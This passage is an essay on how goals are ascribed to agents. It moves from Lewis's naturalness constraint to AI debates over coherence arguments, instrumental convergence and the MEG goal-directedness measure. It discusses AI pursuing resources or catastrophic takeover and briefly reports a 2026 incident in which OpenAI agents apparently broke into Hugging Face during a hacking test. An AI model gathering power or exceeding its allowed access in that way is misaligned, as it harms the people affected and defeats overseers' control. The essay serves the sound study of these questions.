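Lewis was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that if our words mean whatever makes our best theory true, they could mean almost anything. In a simple example from *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007), "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. Every predicate changes to match, so that "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal whenever Billy runs. The sentence "Billy runs" is then true in the same circumstances as before, and so is every other sentence.

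Someone might try to block deviant interpretations by adding a rule that words refer to natural properties. For Putnam, that rule is just more theory, another sentence that a deviant interpretation can make true by giving "natural" and "refer" deviant meanings. It doesn't help the collector to insist that she wants green stones and not grue ones, because an interpreter can take her "green" to mean grue.

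Lewis replies that the constraint doesn't depend on anyone's stating it. A correct interpretation has to assign natural properties, which is different from making a sentence about natural properties true. Similarly, if a law requires two witnesses to sign a will for it to be valid, adding the sentence "two witnesses have signed this" doesn't replace their signatures.

I think this is a good answer to the charge that the constraint is just more theory, but it doesn't show that the constraint exists. Lewis argues that it must exist because our words certainly have fairly definite meanings: "we are off the ground, so there must be another way to fly." Someone who doubts that some properties are objectively more natural than others may feel less certain of this. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it takes classes of things to be real and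 also divides them into arbitrary and natural ones.

### Whether naturalness acts directly

Many philosophers credit Lewis with the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held this view. Lewis had a detailed theory that sentence meanings depend on conventions, and so on what speakers intend and expect. In his reply to Putnam, he set this theory aside to argue on Putnam's terms. Schwarz adds that Lewis often defended theories he did not believe, and once criticized one of his own theories in an article published under his cat's name. Schwarz later answered critics who think the two theories of meaning are compatible.

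Weatherson takes a middle position in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, arguing that naturalness affects what words mean indirectly. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, reasonableness affects which beliefs a charitable interpreter ascribes, and those beliefs help to determine what words mean. Schwarz agrees that any influence on words is indirect, but he doubts that naturalness is needed even for interpreting thoughts. For ascribing goals, the question about thoughts is the one that matters.

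In Schwarz's example, a diner named Mary orders mushroom soup. She might want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believe that she has received some. She might also want a saucer of mud, like the speaker Anscombe imagined. Mud is hardly less natural than soup in any objective sense, so we exclude that desire by using everyday knowledge of what people want. We also know that people don't believe in soup that turns into kangaroos, and Schwarz suspects that this kind of everyday knowledge is enough to rule out the strange interpretations.

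That may be true of Mary, but the collector is a harder case because there is a grue-like goal for every date. A list of things people don't want would never end unless some general rule covered them all. The rule would have to specify which differences between emeralds matter, and Lewis introduced naturalness to do that. The list also covers only human beings, so it wouldn't help us interpret a creature that might like mud.

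Weatherson thinks naturalness is needed but distinguishes two kinds. M-naturalness, the metaphysician's kind, makes things objectively alike and appears in the laws of nature. E-naturalness makes it reasonable to generalize from observed cases to unobserved ones. Colors have little M-naturalness, yet we generalize about them easily. Being an electron is very M-natural, but we can generalize from one electron to the next only if we already know that electrons form a natural kind. Weatherson also compares the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green with that of being in a world where all are grue. Everything in such a world has the corresponding property, so sharing it doesn't make things objectively alike. But it takes much less evidence to believe that one is in the green world than in the grue one. He concludes that E-naturalness is the kind that determines what people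 think.

He also argues that everyone needs E-naturalness. Let "grurple" apply to things that are green if I observe them and purple if I don't, and define similar words for red, blue and other colors. If all these properties were equally natural, the emeralds I have seen would support every prediction about the next one equally, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

This explains why we should ascribe ordinary beliefs to the collector. If she expects emeralds to stay green and still doesn't stock up before 2030, that counts against her wanting grue ones. But ordinary beliefs don't always imply an ordinary goal. We can keep the table's probabilities for the green reading but assign a value of 0 to both worlds in which the unseen emeralds are green. In the worlds where they are blue, we assign 90 to buying and 72 to declining. The expected values are again 9 and 7.2. She now has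 sensible beliefs and a strange hope, and standards for how much evidence a belief requires don't count against the hope. An interpreter would need a separate standard for what it is reasonable to want.

### Money and fair wages

Physics has no terms for a fair wage or for money, which can be metal, paper or an entry in a bank's computer. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011), Williams admits to having no clue what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. If no such definition exists, Lewis's measure gives these things no rank.

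If the definitions exist but are enormously long, the measure still works against rivals that build on the ordinary goal. Wanting money until 2030 and seashells afterwards takes longer to define than wanting money, because its definition includes the definition of money and adds to it. But some rivals don't have this form. Suppose an employee has accepted every job that paid at least 20 euros an hour, which she considers fair, and refused all the others. She might want a fair wage, or she might just want at least 20 euros an hour. The 20-euro goal is surely closer to physics, which makes it more eligible. But if her rent doubled, she would ask for more, so wanting a fair wage fits her behavior better. Neither Lewis nor his critics have said how much eligibility makes up for a given loss of fit.

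Williams's 2007 paper shows that a measure of eligibility based on physics can give badly wrong results. It argues against a theory on which our words mean whatever makes our shared platitudes true, with eligibility as the tiebreaker. Suppose the platitudes are consistent and don't imply that there are infinitely many things. A theorem by the logician Leon Henkin then yields an interpretation on which all our words are about whole numbers and all the platitudes are true. Since this interpretation uses only finitely many numbers, someone could in principle write it out as a long list. The length of the ordinary interpretation, unlike the length of the list, depends on what matter consists of. If quarks consisted of smaller particles, the definition of "human" in basic terms would be longer, and each further layer of particles would lengthen it again. With enough layers, the interpretation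 about numbers is the more eligible one. According to the theory, people in such a world would live just as we do but be talking about numbers. Williams adds that, for all we know, our own world has enough layers.

Weatherson replies that this doesn't work against Lewis's actual theory, which has to make sense of what people do. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if O'Leary was talking about beer but not if he was stating a fact about numbers. The reply works at least as well for goals, since wanting to acquire a number wouldn't explain why someone goes to an auction. It doesn't help with the employee, because both of her possible goals explain her choice of jobs.

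One of three repairs Williams considered in 2011 is to count some properties from biology, geology and other sciences as perfectly natural, which shortens the definitions. It is still not clear how to define artifacts or thick ethical terms such as "fair". And if psychology counts as one of these sciences, wanting might itself be a perfectly natural property, in which case Lewis could not explain desire in other terms, as he hoped to.

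Another repair drops definitions and takes it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. But an interpreter has to compare whole interpretations, and a ranking of single properties may not be enough to do that. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". A gives two of the words more natural meanings than B does, B gives two of them more natural meanings than C does, and C gives two of them more natural meanings than A does. If we rank the interpretations by which does better on most of the words, the ranking is circular, like Maurice's preferences, and no interpretation is best.

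The remaining repair is to measure the length of definitions in an ordinary language such as English. Money and fairness then count as more natural, because English has short words for them. But if the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than "green", we would wrongly interpret it as meaning something closer to green. On this measure, creatures in an alien environment would also find it hard to think about the things around them if English had no words for those things.

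### Whose similarities count

If naturalness is a fact about the world, the collector's goal can be a fact too. Suppose an observer who grew up with "green" and one who grew up with "grue" disagree about her goal. Then one of them is mistaken, even if nothing she does will ever show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a skeptical view on which ranking properties by naturalness only projects human concerns and purposes onto the world. On that view, the observer who grew up with "grue" is only using a different ranking, and the collector's goal depends on who is interpreting her. Lewis rejected any theory that defines natural properties as the ones we happen to think about, because he thought interpreting our thoughts already requires a ranking.

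Weatherson leaves room for an intermediate view in which e-naturalness depends on how human beings generalize or on which properties tend to occur together in nature. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) likewise explores versions of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that do without natural properties. Even if e-naturalness depends on human beings, goals need not be a matter of opinion. Whether a berry is poisonous to people depends on human bodies, but a visitor from another planet could find out by studying us. The visitor could also learn how humans generalize and conclude that, by the human standard, the collector wants green emeralds.

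But that gives no reason to apply the human standard to anyone else. It might be fairer to judge every creature by its own way of generalizing. A creature that had seen only green emeralds and was surprised in 2030 when the new ones were not blue would then count as having expected grue ones, and perhaps as having wanted them. But surprise can't reveal what a creature expects of emeralds it will never see, so Lewis's swap would still leave its hopes about those emeralds undetermined.

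## A robot that only twitches: the dispute over coherence arguments

Lewis and his critics wanted to know what determines an existing person's beliefs and desires. Some AI researchers have instead tried to predict something about the goals of machines that nobody has built yet, assuming little more than that these machines will be very capable. Their arguments rely on what an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose.

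### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It has an apple and 10 euros. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The machine accepts each time and ends up with an apple and 9.97 euros. The trader can repeat this until the money runs out. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Maurice was caught in one when he paid three euros to get back his own mountaineering ticket.

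The machine's strategy is dominated, which means another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Keeping the apple would have saved three cents. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids losses like this must maximize expected utility.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used coherence arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. In a talk at Stanford, he gave the example of a hospital that tries to save as many lives as it can. If it spends a million euros on a treatment that saves one patient when another treatment would save ten for the same money, it could save nine more people by switching. Once the hospital has made every such improvement, it spends as if it were maximizing a single quantity. This is unsurprising, because the example assumes from the start that the hospital wants to save lives.

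Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), quotes Yudkowsky's thesis as "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". The idea is that humans can't expect to catch a much smarter agent wasting its resources, since the agent would have noticed the waste too. It might still leave some waste alone if fixing it cost more than it was worth. *there are no coherence theorems* breaks the argument into steps:

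1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

Writers then usually add that such an AI will probably seem goal-directed and may be dangerous.

The post denies that any theorem establishes step 1. One reader replied that a critic would need better arguments against completeness, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that preferences have no gaps. Suppose a machine has an apple and a cent, and has no preference between an apple and a book, whether or not the apple comes with the cent. It might swap the apple and the cent for the book, then swap the book for an apple, and so lose a cent. But it can avoid this if it remembers what it has given up and refuses anything worse,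 so at least in this case, a gap in its preferences doesn't force it into a loss.

### Three machines without goals

Rohin Shah's 2018 reply, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants the three steps but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. He imagines a robot that constantly twitches, a machine that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A", and a machine that follows a table listing one randomly generated action for every possible history. None of them seems to be aiming at anything, yet all three maximize a utility function over histories, the trivial one that assigns 1 to what they do. Nobody can exploit them, and it is unclear what exploiting a twitching robot would mean.

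It is easy to confuse a robot that twitches with one that wants to twitch. A commenter suggested that the robot could still be a threat, since it might gather resources to protect itself from breaking down so it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, but he had in mind something like a random number generator wired to motors, which won't protect itself from anything. If it breaks down one afternoon, the utility function it was maximizing assigned 1 to breaking down that afternoon.

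Shah answers the possible objection that these machines are too stupid to matter by pointing out that one could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately while its actions ignore the predictions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem. He also separates two reasons for expecting advanced AI to have goals, which are that intelligence by itself implies them and that people are particularly likely to build machines that have them. His post attacks only the first.

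The same distinction affects a common worry about AI, that a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a trivial function is slightly wrong because it assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing it leads to a sore toe. Shah thinks the worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Such functions are a small, unusual subset of the functions over histories.

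Dreier's essay on rational preference had made the point about finely described options decades earlier, and Shah later wrote that the essay contains basically all the technical content of his post.

### Circling among three states

Many readers thought Shah had attacked a claim nobody made. They said Yudkowsky was obviously thinking of machines that care about states of the world, and that the trivial utility function doesn't work for those machines.

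Suppose a machine can be in one of three states, A, B or C, and at each step it can move to any of them or stay where it is. Each state has a fixed reward R, which the machine collects at every step it spends there. A reward one step later counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the most the machine can collect from the moment it arrives in state s:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\{V(A), V(B), V(C)\}.$$

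Circling from A to B to C and back to A is never the only best policy. If it were, V(B) would have to be greater than V(C), because in A the machine moves to B when it could have moved to C. But V(C) would also have to be greater than V(B), because in B it moves to C when it could have stayed. Circling can tie for best only if all three states have the same reward, and then all policies are equally good.

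With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go to C and stay there. From C, staying yields 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while circling yields about 20.4.

If the moves themselves can earn rewards, circling can be the best policy. One such scheme gives 1 for each move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and 0 for every other move, including staying. A machine that circles earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10, and any departure from the circle lowers that total. This scheme is the trivial function again, with its reward divided among the steps.

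A policy here assigns a next state to each of the three states, so there are 3³ = 27 policies. The number that can be uniquely best depends on what the reward may depend on:

| What the reward may depend on | Policies that can be uniquely best |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same reward everywhere) | 0 |
| The state | 3 |
| The move | 27 |

Under each of the three policies in the middle row, the machine goes to one state (A, B or C) from anywhere and stays there. So if an observer is told that the machine maximizes a fixed reward on states, and that the rewards differ, she can rule out the other 24 policies in advance. If she is told only that it maximizes some reward on moves, she can't rule out any.

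The middle row depends on several details. If some moves are impossible, circling can be the best policy. For instance, a delivery van may earn money only at the customer's door but have to reload at the depot before each return. Circling is also easy to justify if the reward may change over time. One commenter described a machine that prefers B at step 1, C at step 2 and A at step 3, then repeats the cycle. Adding a clock to the description of the state has the same effect as letting the reward change.

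Shah therefore doubted that switching to world states would make the argument work, unless the states are very coarse and include only the features people care about. In the fruit example, the state includes the machine's money as well as its fruit, so the machine never returns to its starting state. Having an apple and 9.97 euros is different from having an apple and 10 euros. A machine that wanted to get rid of its money would make the same trades. To call the trades a loss, an observer has to assume that the machine values money, just as economists assume that shoppers want more of each good.

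The restriction can also exclude too much. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveler who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveler wanted to spend time in Paris and then come home, which is a preference about a sequence. Someone who wants a fair trial likewise cares about more than the verdict. Under a theory that allowed only preferences over the final state, both people would be confused.

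Shah agreed with readers that AI might well care about states. But he argued that because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows whole histories as outcomes, the argument then relies on an intuition about AI and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Ngo examined the disagreement in 2019 and concluded that Shah was broadly right, although the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested. Ngo later lost confidence in two definitions he had used but stood by his overall argument.

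Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed a more careful restriction, to instrumental reward functions. Roughly, such a function must give two histories the same reward if they leave the machine with the same prospects whatever it does next. In the three-state world, the future looks the same from B whether the machine came from A or had been in B all along. An instrumental reward therefore can't be higher for coming from A than for staying in B, so it can't justify circling. In Kosoy's view, this restriction makes the machine an optimizer of its environment's state, which she considers a better model of goal-directedness than one that allows every reward.

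The proposal also settles, at least in principle, which details belong in the state, without requiring an observer to decide what people care about. But it excludes less than one might hope. If the machine leaves footprints that it can look at later, different routes to B give it different prospects, so the reward can depend on the route again. The proposal also still allows a constant reward, and a reward for lying in a particular place, which a stone maximizes by lying there.

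### What the machine would have done

A reviewer of Shah's post called the statement that all behavior can be rationalized "wildly misleading". The reviewer argued, among other things, that the argument from histories works less well when we know a system's full counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would have done in other circumstances, which we can often find out in practice. Shah agreed that the claim that a system maximizes expected utility is not vacuous once we know its counterfactual behavior.

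He conceded too much, because his own construction starts from the machine's complete policy. That policy maximizes the trivial function in every environment, so testing the machine in another environment will never reveal behavior that conflicts with the function.

The useful counterfactuals change what an action brings about. Suppose that pulling a lever to the left takes the machine to B and pulling it to the right takes it to C, and the machine pulls left. We swap the connections and let the machine know. If it now pulls right, it ends up in B again, as a machine that prefers B would. If it still pulls left, it ends up in C, and no fixed strict preference between B and C fits both choices. But a utility function over histories that assigns 1 to pulling left does fit both. So the test is informative only if we have already excluded functions that reward the pull itself.

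Counterfactuals matter because a single move from A to B fits some reward on states. An observer can find the contradiction only if she knows what the machine would do in B and C.

Shah still maintained that such knowledge isn't available for the argument he was attacking, which concerns future AI described only as intelligent. He agreed with the reviewer about actual systems. The reviewer's example was a bacterium that swims in search of food and has limited energy. It is fairly obvious what counts as a resource for the bacterium, so a coherence theorem can yield predictions that may turn out to be wrong. Finding that the bacterium wasted energy in a way that brought it no extra food would therefore be new information about it.

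Ronny Fernandez responded in December 2019 that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximizer is the observer's best way of predicting it. People predict a chess program by asking what move would help it win, because working through its code by hand would take far too long. Nobody predicts the twitching robot that way, because a program that prints "it twitches again" predicts it just as well as one that models the whole universe and looks for the best twitch.

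Shah objected that, by this standard, the laptops of many people he knows have goals, because those people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues a goal. He asked whether they should worry that their laptops will take over the world. Someone replied in the same thread that the definition was meant to cover mice too, and nobody thinks mice are dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimizer in our best model of it becomes more powerful. This answers the worry about laptops, but whether a system has goals still depends on what the observer knows.

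### Pressure toward goals

Grace objected that Shah had argued in terms of logical implication when what matters is probability. A coherent agent could behave in any way, but that doesn't make all behaviors equally likely. She also argued that finding a utility function that fits a machine's behavior doesn't show that the machine is coherent, because coherence also depends on what happens inside it.

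In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer can always say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it actually has preferences about memberships and money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behavior will change.

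Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

She guesses that resolving such conflicts would usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing dolphin rides or one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less, just as a car gets further with one driver than with two who take turns driving to different places.

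According to AI Impacts, this pressure will change a system from within only under something like these conditions:

- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough for it to care.
- It responds by becoming coherent and does not conclude that losing money must be good.
- It is able to alter its preferences.

Pressure toward coherence may also come from designers who want a less wasteful product, or from competition. Nobody knows how strong it is. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

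Shah replied that he didn't dispute most of this. Grace starts with a creature that already cares about something and explains how it might come to pursue that more consistently. Shah had been objecting to an earlier step, the inference from being intelligent to caring about anything. He doubted it was accurate to say that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about things. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals, but she pictured a gradient, with a force pulling systems that have weak goals toward stronger ones. Readers had often thought Shah was denying this. Because people also use "imply" to mean "make more likely", one reader suggested replacing it in his title with "entail", and the title now uses that word.

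Ngo objected instead that nobody has explained what inner preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside a creature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behavior, so the trivial utility functions qualify again. Ngo compares utility to the health points that characters have in video games. Health points have something to do with health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a doctor trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers. Another commenter thought it would be a great advance in medicine to prove that good triage requires something like health points. Ngo accepted this for triage, where doctors only have to set priorities, but not for designing the liver.

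His complaint doesn't refute Grace's example. If engineers found that separate components of the assistant program score memberships and prices with different weights, the conflict would be a fact about the program. But they would have to examine the program's internals to find that out, because a record of its purchases wouldn't be enough.

### The missing premise

In the second half of 2026, a commenter under Shah's post argued that the objection had never addressed the real argument. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. If the reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles earn less, so training removes them. The commenter thinks evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. A machine with an infinite preference for histories full of circular trades is conceivable,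 but training would remove that preference. As evidence, the commenter cited a July 2026 incident in which, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to do this.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, which requires some explanation. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will do alarming things such as gathering resources. On this reading, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts, and training is a good explanation of why outcomes matter to the agent.

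The second commenter seems right about the logic. In the three-state world, training with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would favor a machine that stays in C over one that circles, because circling earns about a third less. But this result depends on the designer's choice to reward states. If the designer had rewarded moves, training would have produced circling. How strongly training discourages a preference over histories also depends on how much the machine loses by acting on it. A machine will keep trading fruit in circles if it values the circle at more than three cents, so the preference needn't be infinite, and training won't discourage the circling if it never charges the machine for it.

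A related argument is that most goals would lead to alarming behavior. The AI researcher Alex Turner proved theorems about rewards drawn at random for the states of a finite world. For most such rewards, a far-sighted optimal policy steers toward parts of the world from which it can reach more final states. Twitching is optimal for only a few. But the result depends on drawing rewards for states. In the example of the lamp and the button, suppose we instead draw a random utility for each of the 64 histories, independently and from the same range. By symmetry, each of the machine's 16,384 ways of behaving is then equally likely to be the best one, so knowing that the machine maximizes its utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

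The objection therefore removes one argument that advanced AI will pursue goals, but doesn't affect the others. Shah has said he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He became more inclined to expect this when it began to seem that deep reinforcement learning might lead to very general AI. Anyone who was sure that advanced AI would pursue goals because a theorem had convinced them should become less sure, but Shah doubts that many people were.

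Kosoy thinks that goal-directed AI is also needed, because defending against dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans. Shah answered that Google Maps makes plans without gathering resources or pursuing anything, and leaves the driving to someone else. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it, whereas a general planner has to build its own model of the world and will learn from it that resources are useful. Kosoy added that people who blindly carry out a plan they don't understand become an extension of the machine. Coherence theorems don't show how useful a planner can be without pursuing anything, which is an engineering question.

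The second commenter in the 2026 exchange expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, so the commenter thinks people trying to make AI safe might be able to build a system that wants results and also wants to get them without deceiving anyone. Its preference against deceit would be a preference over histories, and the system would sometimes give up a better result to satisfy it. Judged by results alone, that choice looks wasteful, but an honest person would do the same, and nobody would call her incoherent.

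## A mouse and its cheese: counting only effects on the world

A preference against deceit and a trivial utility function are both about a system's own conduct. An observer can exclude the trivial functions by counting only goals about the effects of that conduct. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this restriction into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

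### Scoring the mouse

In their example, a mouse sits in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves one way, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. An observer computes its score in four steps:

1. She chooses a decision variable (whether the mouse goes left or right) and a target variable (whether it gets the cheese). The goal may depend only on the target.
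2. She picks a utility function on the target, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of expected utility that some policy can attain, she finds the most random policy that attains it. For an expected utility of 0.6, this policy goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.
4. She finds which of these model policies best predicts the real mouse, and how much better it does than a coin toss.

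The model policies are as random as possible so that they assume nothing about the mouse except how successful it is. Because there is one for every level of success, a clumsy mouse can score above zero too. The observer rates a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big],$$

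where $\pi$ is the mouse's policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the model policies from step 3, $o_D$ is what the mouse observes before decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options it has.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best model assigns the same probability, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score measures how strongly the mouse's behavior favors the best model over coin tosses. If the first mouse gets the cheese in eight runs out of ten, that record is about seven times as probable under the best model as under coin tosses. For the second mouse, which gets it in all ten, the ratio is 1,024.

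For a single decision, the model policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At β = 0, it chooses each option with equal probability. The 0.8 mouse has β = ln 2, which makes going to the cheese four times as likely as going away. Doubling all the utilities expresses the same preferences, and it doesn't change the score because the observer tries every β. An older method plugs the utilities into the formula with β = 1, so its score depends on their scale. It predicts the mouse that always gets the cheese with an average log probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones.

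β can also be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 too, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple repair, which is to give the score a minus sign whenever a policy does worse than chance.

Of the two kinds of trivial utility function, the constant one now scores zero. Every policy attains the same expected utility under it, so using it to predict the system gives only the coin toss, which is the baseline for the score. But the function that assigns 1 to what the system does and 0 to everything else would get the highest possible score, because only one policy maximizes it. The score therefore favors this kind of trivial function, and only the choice of target excludes it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if a system's own actions may be targets and the class of utility functions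 is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

### Easy goals and narrow goals

An observer often doesn't know which utility function to test, so she can try every function on the target and keep the highest score. For the cheese, only three functions matter, since the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust it until the score stops rising.

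They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right one without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it an extra square up. It gets 10 points for each step in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they extended the goal to two, three and four squares and scored the best policy for each size.

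| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any reward on squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half, though it rises a little at the end. Doing well is strong evidence of aiming at the goal when there is one goal square, because few policies do well, and weaker evidence when there are four, because many do. The right-hand column stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it also does very well under a narrower reward that counts only those squares. Few other policies do well under that reward.

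An observer who knew only the scores would thus ascribe a narrower goal to the agent than its designers gave it. This wouldn't be unreasonable, since an agent that never visits the far squares gives no sign of valuing them. But the measure therefore gives higher scores to goals that are hard to achieve by accident, whether or not the system was built for them.

In the top row, the search found only 34.3 on average, less than the true reward scores. A perfect search would never end up below the true reward, which is itself a reward on squares. The algorithm can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound, and a low score for an unknown goal could mean that the search failed.

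The other experiment used policies that choose at random some of the time and otherwise make the best move. As the share of random choices rose from 10 to 90 percent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to about 0.01, and the highest score found for any reward fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Scores should fall as choices become more random, but 2.4 is very low for an agent that makes the best move at least nine times out of ten, given that the flawless agent scored 37.8. A likely reason is that the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy with random lapses is as likely to choose at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

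### Three choices of target

How much the restriction on targets excludes depends on which targets the observer picks. The table gives the highest score that any utility function yields for each of the mouse's four deterministic policies.

| The mouse's rule | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: the side it ends up on | Target: where the cheese was, and whether it gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
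| Go to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the first target, a mouse that always goes left scores zero, as one would hope, because it gets the cheese half the time. With the second target, it gets the maximum score, and the mouse that follows the cheese gets zero. In the last column, every mouse gets the maximum. The two facts in that column are where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it. Neither is an action of the mouse, but together they determine which way it went. The always-left mouse maximizes a function that assigns 1 if the cheese was on the left and the mouse got it, or on the right and the mouse missed it. This is the trivial utility function again, written without mentioning the mouse's movements.

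So the observer has to exclude from the list of targets both actions and any combination of facts from which actions can be inferred. Kosoy's proposal had the same problem with a machine that leaves footprints.

The observer can't solve this by counting only effects and ignoring the circumstances in which the system acts. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some systems take instructions. A robot that goes left or right as its owner tells it ends up on each side half the time, so it scores zero if the side is the only target. To see that the robot is obedient, the observer must count the instruction too. But then a robot that always does the opposite, or one that ignores its owner and always goes left, scores just as high. To distinguish obedience from these other behaviors, she has to make "the robot went where it was told" the target, which she can do only if she has already thought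 of obedience.

Moving the target further into the future makes the test stricter. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system scores at least as high toward the earlier state as toward the later outcome. They see this as an advantage, because an agent with plans for next week will also look goal-directed toward tomorrow's state, so an observer needn't wait a week to detect it. But the theorem also implies that scores tend to rise as the target gets closer to the action, and when the target is the action itself, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

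The MEG score also depends on which options the observer counts. Take the stone that lies still for three steps, and let the target be where it lies. If the observer counts moving as an option at each step, the stone gets the maximum score of 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. If she counts only staying put, it scores zero, because chance already predicts a single option perfectly. This is progress, since removing the option did not help when the question was only whether some utility function fits, but the observer has to know something about stones to know which option to remove. Removing options doesn't work for a marble on a tray that someone tilts left or right at random, because the marble does roll both ways. It always ends up at the low end, so it scores 0.69 for that target, the same as a mouse that always goes to the cheese. MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with random choice, and not with gravity,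 which predicts the marble equally well.

### A missing cheese and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard object to the measure with several variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so all strategies are equally good. They argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed toward anything it cannot influence.

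This doesn't follow for MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero toward anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in that grid, so all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. But the equal scores mean only that no behavior in that grid gives any evidence of being directed toward the cheese. The example does show that a hungry mouse in an empty grid may want cheese very much and still score zero. To detect that goal, the observer would have to add some cheese and watch again.

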